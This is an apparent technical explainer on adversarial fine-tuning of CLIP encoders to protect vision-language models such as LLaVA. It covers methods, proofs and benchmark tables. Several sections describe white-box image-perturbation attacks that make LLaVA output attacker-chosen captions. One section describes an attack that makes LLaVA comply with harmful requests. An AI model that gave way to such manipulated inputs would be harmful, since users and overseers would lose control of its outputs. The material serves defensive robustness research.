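Training an encoder on perturbed images makes it much harder to attack. LLaVA's captions become nonsense under a white-box attack at 4/255, but with an encoder trained this way they keep about 40% of their clean CIDEr score. The protection is weaker against larger perturbations, and the encoder usually loses some accuracy on clean images.

### How adversarial training works

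Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss on each training image. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging perturbed version of each image. With $\theta$ for the weights of the network $F_\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the network in its current state, usually a few steps of PGD. The outer minimum is a normal weight update, computed on the perturbed image. Each update changes the network, so old perturbations lose their effect and the program computes new ones for every batch. With ten PGD steps, a batch takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. Stronger attacks such as AutoAttack would take far too long. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Robustness in Both Domains*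 that training on PGD perturbations, which are faster to compute, also protects against stronger attacks.

The weighted sum $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$ shows what this kind of training changes. Let $y$ be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and measure each pixel value from its average over all pictures. Let $\mu_i$ be the average of $y\,x_i$, which is larger the better pixel $i$ separates the two classes. On clean images, the average score in favour of the right class is $\sum_i w_i\mu_i$. The worst perturbation subtracts $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which leaves

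$$\sum_i\big(w_i\mu_i-\varepsilon|w_i|\big).$$

A pixel with a positive $\mu_i$ and a positive weight contributes $w_i(\mu_i-\varepsilon)$, so it helps only if $\mu_i$ is larger than the budget $\varepsilon$. With a budget of 4/255, a pixel with $\mu_i$ = 1/255 is useful on clean images and harmful under attack. Adversarial training therefore makes this classifier ignore faint patterns, along with any real information they contain.

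### Fine-tuning CLIP with labels

The first methods for CLIP started from the finished encoder and fine-tuned it, which is much cheaper than training a new one. Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA in 2023. It uses the labels of ImageNet and turns each of the $K$ class names into a sentence $t_k$, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP's text encoder $\psi$ stays fixed, and only the image encoder $\phi$ changes. For a perturbed image $z$ of class $y$, the loss is

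$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(y,z)=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}.$$

This loss is similar to the image half of CLIP's loss, but it uses the class names instead of the captions in a batch. PGD searches for the $z$ that raises the loss most, and the update changes $\phi$ to lower the loss.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out that the loss involves only a fixed list of class names, so training can distort an image's relation to every other text, such as a caption about the weather or the name of a type of car, without increasing the loss.

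The cosine causes a separate problem because it ignores length. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both have a cosine of 0.6 with (1, 0), so TeCoA's loss is the same for both, and an embedding's length can drift during training. This doesn't affect a classifier that uses cosines, but a vision-language model takes the vectors at their full length, and its connector was trained on the lengths that the original CLIP produces. Retraining the connector could correct for the drift in length but not for the distorted relation to other texts.

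### Fine-tuning CLIP without labels

Schlarmann's team designed FARE to avoid both problems. A frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$, computes the embedding of the clean image, and the encoder in training has to reproduce it from the perturbed image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

If the original embedding is (3, 4), an output of (6, 8) points in the same direction but still has a loss of 25. The clean image is also within the perturbation budget, so a small loss keeps its embedding close to the original too. FARE needs no labels or text encoder. Bhagwatkar and colleagues later used the same kind of loss for discrete tokenizers.

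A theorem in the FARE paper shows that keeping the embedding in place also preserves its similarity to texts. If $a=\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)$ is the original embedding and $b=\phi(x)$ the fine-tuned one, then for any text $t$,

$$\big|\cos(b,\psi(t))-\cos(a,\psi(t))\big|\ \le\ \min\left(\frac{2}{\|a\|},\ \frac{2}{\|b\|}\right)\|b-a\|.$$

The proof is short. A cosine is a dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1, so the two cosines cannot differ by more than the distance between the scaled embeddings. That distance satisfies

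$$\left\|\frac{a}{\|a\|}-\frac{b}{\|b\|}\right\|\ \le\ \frac{\|a-b\|}{\|a\|}+\frac{\big|\,\|a\|-\|b\|\,\big|}{\|a\|}\ \le\ \frac{2\,\|a-b\|}{\|a\|},$$

and swapping $a$ and $b$ gives the other bound. If the original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 1, no cosine changes by more than 0.2. This is a loose limit, since photographs usually reach a cosine of only about 0.3 with a simple caption, so the embedding has to move much less for the theorem to be useful.

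The same argument works if $b$ comes from a perturbed image. A small FARE loss therefore protects comparisons with every possible text. But training makes the loss small only on the training images and only for the perturbations that PGD finds, so FARE, unlike randomised smoothing, guarantees nothing about a new image.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover LLaVA. The embedding in both losses is the single vector that CLIP compares with captions, while LLaVA's connector receives the patch tokens. FARE can stabilise the patch tokens only indirectly, through the layers that produce both them and the single vector, so evidence that it helps LLaVA has to come from experiments.

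Fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. It made two passes through ImageNet, processing 2.6 million images, or 0.02% of the 12.8 billion that CLIP processed. The share of compute is higher than the share of images because each batch also required ten PGD steps to search for adversarial perturbations.

### FARE and TeCoA in LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues put the new encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B without changing the connector or the language model. They then ran the white-box attack that had reduced the original model's scores to almost zero. The table averages two captioning tests (COCO and Flickr30k) and two question-answering tests (VQAv2 and TextVQA). The average mixes CIDEr scores with percentages, so it is useful only for comparing encoders.

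| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE's advantage over TeCoA is largest on clean images, at almost ten points, and shrinks to between one and five points under attack. The advantage also depends on the task. With both encoders trained and attacked at 4/255, FARE scored 40.9 on COCO captions and TeCoA scored 35.3, but TeCoA was slightly ahead on VQAv2, with 31.7% to FARE's 30.5%.

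Classification tests confirm the problem with training on fixed class names. Under attack at 4/255, TeCoA's accuracy on ImageNet was 44.3%, eleven points above FARE's, but both averaged about 32% on 13 other datasets under the same attack. At identifying car models in clean pictures, the original CLIP scored 77.9%, FARE 63.8% and TeCoA 37.9%.

Robust encoders are much better than the original encoder at preventing an attacker from dictating a caption. The 10,000-step attack that succeeded in all 150 attempts on the original LLaVA never succeeded when the encoder was FARE or TeCoA trained at 4/255. With the versions trained at 2/255, three attempts succeeded against FARE and five against TeCoA, all at the larger attack budget of 4/255. Even with no successes in 150 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 2%.

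### Adding captions

FARE's inner search pushes the embedding away from its original position in any direction. An attacker who wants a wrong caption gains most by moving the embedding away from what the caption should describe. Two newer methods therefore add captions to the training loss.

Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, measured the difference with captions of about 50 words that another model had written for ImageNet pictures. The average cosine between a clean picture and its caption was 0.313. Perturbations from TeCoA's search lowered it to 0.203 and those from FARE's to 0.157. A search that combined FARE's loss with a caption loss lowered it to 0.091. Their method, QT-AFT, trains on this combination. For a batch of images $x_i$ with captions $t_i$ and perturbed versions $z_i$, the loss is

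$$L_{\text{QT-AFT}}=\sum_i\left[\big\|\phi(z_i)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2-\lambda\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_j))/\tau}}\right],$$

where $\tau$ sets the scale of the cosines and $\lambda$, the weight of the caption term, is 10. They tested two sizes of encoder on classification datasets that the training had not used, with AutoAttack at 4/255:

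| Method | ViT-B/16: clean | ViT-B/16: attacked | ViT-L/14: clean | ViT-L/14: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3% | 21.8% | 46.2% | 25.0% |
| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 25.5% |
| QT-AFT | 51.6% | 25.8% | 57.2% | 24.7% |

QT-AFT clearly leads FARE with the smaller encoder but seems to fall behind under attack with the larger one, ViT-L/14, which is the size LLaVA uses. The reversal comes from PCAM, one of the 12 datasets in the ViT-L/14 averages. The task in PCAM is to tell whether a microscope image of tissue shows cancer. FARE scored 48.0% on it with and without an attack, as a classifier would if it gave every image the same answer. QT-AFT scored 60.7% on clean images and 28.4% under attack. On the other 11 datasets, QT-AFT leads under attack by an average of 24.3% to 23.5%. Captions therefore seem to help the larger encoder's resistance only slightly, although they improve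 its clean accuracy.

The wording of the captions also affects robustness. When the researchers deleted adjectives and adverbs, the smaller encoder's accuracy under attack fell from 25.8% to 24.3%. Deleting nouns lowered accuracy more on average but raised the score on a dataset of textures from 14.6% to 20.8%, probably because its labels are adjectives such as "striped".

DAFT, a method from July 2026, uses the captions that people wrote for COCO. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, combine FARE's loss with a comparison of two captions:

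$$L_{\text{DAFT}}=\max\big\{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t^-))-\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t^+))+a,\ 0\big\}+\gamma\,\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Here $t^+$ is the image's own caption and $t^-$ is the other caption in the batch that is closest to the perturbed image. The margin $a$ is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. If the cosine is 0.25 with $t^+$ and 0.20 with $t^-$, the first term is 0.20 − 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.15. The term reaches zero only when the cosine with $t^+$ is at least 0.2 higher than the cosine with $t^-$.

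The older methods were retrained on COCO with the same perturbation budget of 4/255, and all the encoders were then tested in LLaVA-1.5-7B with the same white-box attack. The table gives averages over two captioning tests (CIDEr) and four question-answering tests (accuracy).

| Encoder | Captions: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Questions: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 102.4 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 55.3% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
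| TeCoA | 64.7 | 26.6 | 20.9 | 43.0% | 26.1% | 21.3% |
| FARE | 82.7 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 48.1% | 29.0% | 23.6% |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 41.5 | 32.7 | 47.5% | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Under attack, DAFT scores about two CIDEr points and one percentage point higher than FARE, but it loses about as much on clean images. Most of DAFT's robustness comes from the part of its loss taken from FARE. At 2/255, an encoder trained on the caption term alone averaged 30.1 on captions, compared with 39.2 for FARE.

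These results also show why gains are comparable only within one experiment. DAFT scored 48.1 on COCO at 4/255. When DAFT's developers retrained FARE and tested it under their own conditions, it scored 45.2, so the like-for-like gain is 2.9 points. Using FARE's published score of 40.9 instead would put the gain at 7.2 points.

### A robust text encoder

CLIP also has a text encoder, and small changes to a text can shift its embeddings just as pixel changes shift those of an image. LLaVA doesn't use this encoder, but image search and many image generators do. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted FARE's loss to text in a method called LEAF. With $s$ for a sentence and $d_{\text{Lev}}$ for the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn $s$ into $s'$, the training objective for each sentence is

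$$\min_\psi\ \max_{d_{\text{Lev}}(s,s')\le k}\ \big\|\psi(s')-\psi_{\text{orig}}(s)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Letters can't be changed by small amounts, as a gradient-based search would require, so the inner search uses trial and error. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position that moves the embedding most, and then tries 50 random characters there. This takes about three seconds per batch of 128 sentences, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for versions of an earlier attack. The search also avoids changes that create new English words, since those could alter the meaning.

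The researchers tested all four combinations of ordinary and robust image and text encoders. The image test was ImageNet classification with perturbations of up to 2/255, and the text test was sorting news stories by topic after an attacker had changed one character.

| Robust encoders | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: attacked | News: clean | News: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
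| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Making either the image encoder or the text encoder robust gives almost no protection to the other. An ordinary text encoder keeps most of its accuracy after a one-character change, while an ordinary image encoder keeps none under a perturbation of 2/255. The researchers did not test attacks that change the image and the text together. They also applied FARE to two larger image encoders, raising their ImageNet accuracy at 2/255 from zero to 48.4% and 41.8%, so the method isn't limited to the encoder size that LLaVA uses.

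### Robust training from the start

FARE has to keep the encoder's output close to CLIP's, which limits how far it can change the encoder. Developers can drop this restriction if they pretrain an encoder on perturbed images and then train the connector and language model to work with it. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) did this with image-text data from the web, and also perturbed the images used to train LLaVA. It reports that robustness improved by about 30% on captioning and 20% on question answering over earlier methods.

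Malik and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison. They used AdvXLCLIP-L, a published encoder the same size as LLaVA's, which its developers had pretrained on perturbed images with web captions. They also retrained FARE for 336 × 336 pixel images, then trained LLaVA in its usual two stages with each encoder. They tested the models with the stronger attack, which uses several reference answers, at a budget of 8/255. The table again shows averages over two captioning and four question-answering tests.

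| Encoder | Captions: clean | 8/255 | Questions: clean | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with LLaVA also trained on perturbed images | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L leads FARE by far more than DAFT does, and it also has better clean scores. But FARE had far less training, with only two passes through ImageNet, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from removing the restriction and how much from the extra data.

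Malik and colleagues conclude that pretraining with captions is critical and that scale alone is insufficient. Their evidence for the second claim is an encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet labels, which scored only 7.3 on captions and 10.1% on questions under the same attack. That encoder was also smaller and had much less training data, so its scores are weak evidence of how training on labels would work at a large scale. A fairer comparison is between two encoders of equal size with the same kind of pretraining, one of which was then trained further on ImageNet labels. Under the strong attack, the encoder without the further training scored 57.2 on COCO, and the one with it scored 43.9. Training on labels at the end seems to remove information that a captioning model needs.

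Training the rest of LLaVA on perturbed images helps only if the encoder is already robust. By default, Malik's team froze the encoder at this stage and trained only the connector and the language model. With the original CLIP encoder, this training lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8, and the scores under the strong attack were zero. The team suggests that the training disrupts the match between image and text when the visual features are fragile. If the frozen encoder's vectors no longer represent the image, the language model may be learning to guess captions that it cannot infer from them. With the robust encoder, training the encoder too reduced the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

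Comparing the visual tokens of clean and perturbed images confirms that a robust encoder works as intended. After the connector, their average cosine similarity was about 0.95 in the fully trained robust model, compared with 0.53 with the original CLIP.

### Lost accuracy on clean images

The most common objection to adversarial training is that it worsens performance on ordinary images, while attacks are rare. With FARE trained at 4/255, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. Its F1 score on POPE, which tests for invented objects, fell from 84.5 to 76.3. The encoder's accuracy at classifying satellite photographs fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. The weighted sum predicts such losses, because small print and fine textures depend on faint differences that adversarial training trains the encoder to ignore.

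Training against smaller perturbations reduces the loss in performance on clean images. The version of FARE trained at 2/255 scored 109.9 on clean COCO captions, compared with 115.5 for the original CLIP and 102.4 for the version trained at 4/255. Large-scale pretraining reduces the loss much further. In Malik's tests, AdvXLCLIP-L scored 120.3 on clean COCO captions, compared with 121.3 for the original CLIP and 122.7 for a larger encoder from the same family as AdvXLCLIP-L. On reading text in images, AdvXLCLIP-L scored 39.0%, the larger encoder 42.3% and CLIP 42.9%. Most of the loss with FARE is therefore avoidable without giving up robustness, but avoiding it takes far more training.

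Adding random noise with the original CLIP encoder, as Malik and colleagues tested, takes less computation than training a robust encoder. It made LLaVA's scores under attack comparable to those of robust models and hardly affected its clean scores. The noise still helped when the attacker averaged the search over many noisy copies, but the researchers say it does not help against an attacker who fully adapts to it. The evidence for robust encoders is stronger here, because the attacks on them already used all of the model's weights.

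### Attacks beyond the training budget

An encoder trained at 4/255 is not trained against larger perturbations. In Malik's tests, LLaVA with FARE scored 108.7 on clean COCO captions and 67.2 under a single-label attack at 4/255. At 8/255, its score fell to 48.6 under the single-label attack and 17.9 under the stronger attack. Attacks that aim for a particular caption, which had failed completely at 4/255 in the original FARE experiments, largely succeeded at 8/255. AdvXLCLIP-L also lost more than half of its COCO score under the stronger attack at 8/255.

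The protection fades gradually, however, and some of it remains at perturbation budgets well beyond those used in training. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests, each with an image perturbed to make the model comply. At 16/255, it complied with 24 requests using the original CLIP and 15 using FARE. At 64/255, it complied with 36 and 23. Without any perturbation, it complied with 12 and 13, so FARE reduced the effect of the perturbed images but did not make the model refuse more harmful requests in general. The researchers call this test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

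Forcing an attacker to use a larger perturbation also helps when someone looks at the image, because the change is easier to see. But the transfer experiments showed that a published robust encoder is a better surrogate for attacks on other models.

### Difficult images without perturbations

Adversarial training prepares an encoder for small pixel changes, but real images mislead models in many other ways. The audit *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) compared 22 models on three kinds of difficult image. The first shows objects with misleading labels attached, such as a sticker with the wrong name. The second is ImageNet-A, a set of difficult but unmodified photographs. The third shows computer-generated animals in unusual scenes, made from prompts the researchers optimised to cause errors.

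Robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of these tests, which covered classification, outlining objects and answering questions. As a group, the robust encoders (four FARE and two TeCoA) correctly classified 34.2% of ImageNet-A and 31.6% of the photographs with misleading labels. Jia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning against artificial perturbations does not carry over to natural variation and may make models more vulnerable to it. SigLIP 2, which has no adversarial training, did best overall.

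These results don't show that adversarial training creates a new vulnerability. In the audit, robust and ordinary CLIP have comparable accuracy on standard ImageNet pictures, but FARE and TeCoA were trained on ImageNet. On the 13 other datasets in Schlarmann's tests, FARE trained at 4/255 lost 12 percentage points of clean accuracy and TeCoA lost 19. An encoder that recognises ordinary objects less well would probably also do worse on difficult photographs, so the audit's results may reflect this known loss of accuracy.

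The study also has a limited scope. Jia and colleagues mostly froze the encoders and attached separate components for each task, and they acknowledge that this may not represent complete vision-language models. They included no encoder with large-scale robust pretraining, so the results don't show whether AdvXLCLIP-L has the same weakness. For a developer considering FARE, though, the scores matter more than the explanation. Misleading signs and cluttered photographs are common in everyday use, and an encoder that handles them worse could cause more errors than it prevents.

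### Robust encoders in current models

None of the training steps covered earlier for the encoders in Muse Glimmer, Keye and Intern-S1-Pro uses perturbed images. Some 2026 developers may still use adversarial training without disclosing it, since companies don't publish every step and many don't describe their encoders at all.

Nearly all the experiments on robust encoders use LLaVA 1.5 or OpenFlamingo, with images of at most 336 × 336 pixels. Current models accept much larger images and compete on reading documents, where FARE's losses were severe. The results for AdvXLCLIP-L suggest that pretraining could avoid most of those losses, but nobody has shown this for a long page of small print. FARE's developers say their method can also be applied to a finished model whose encoder had further training, with little extra computation. A developer could therefore test it on a current model without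 repeating the original training.
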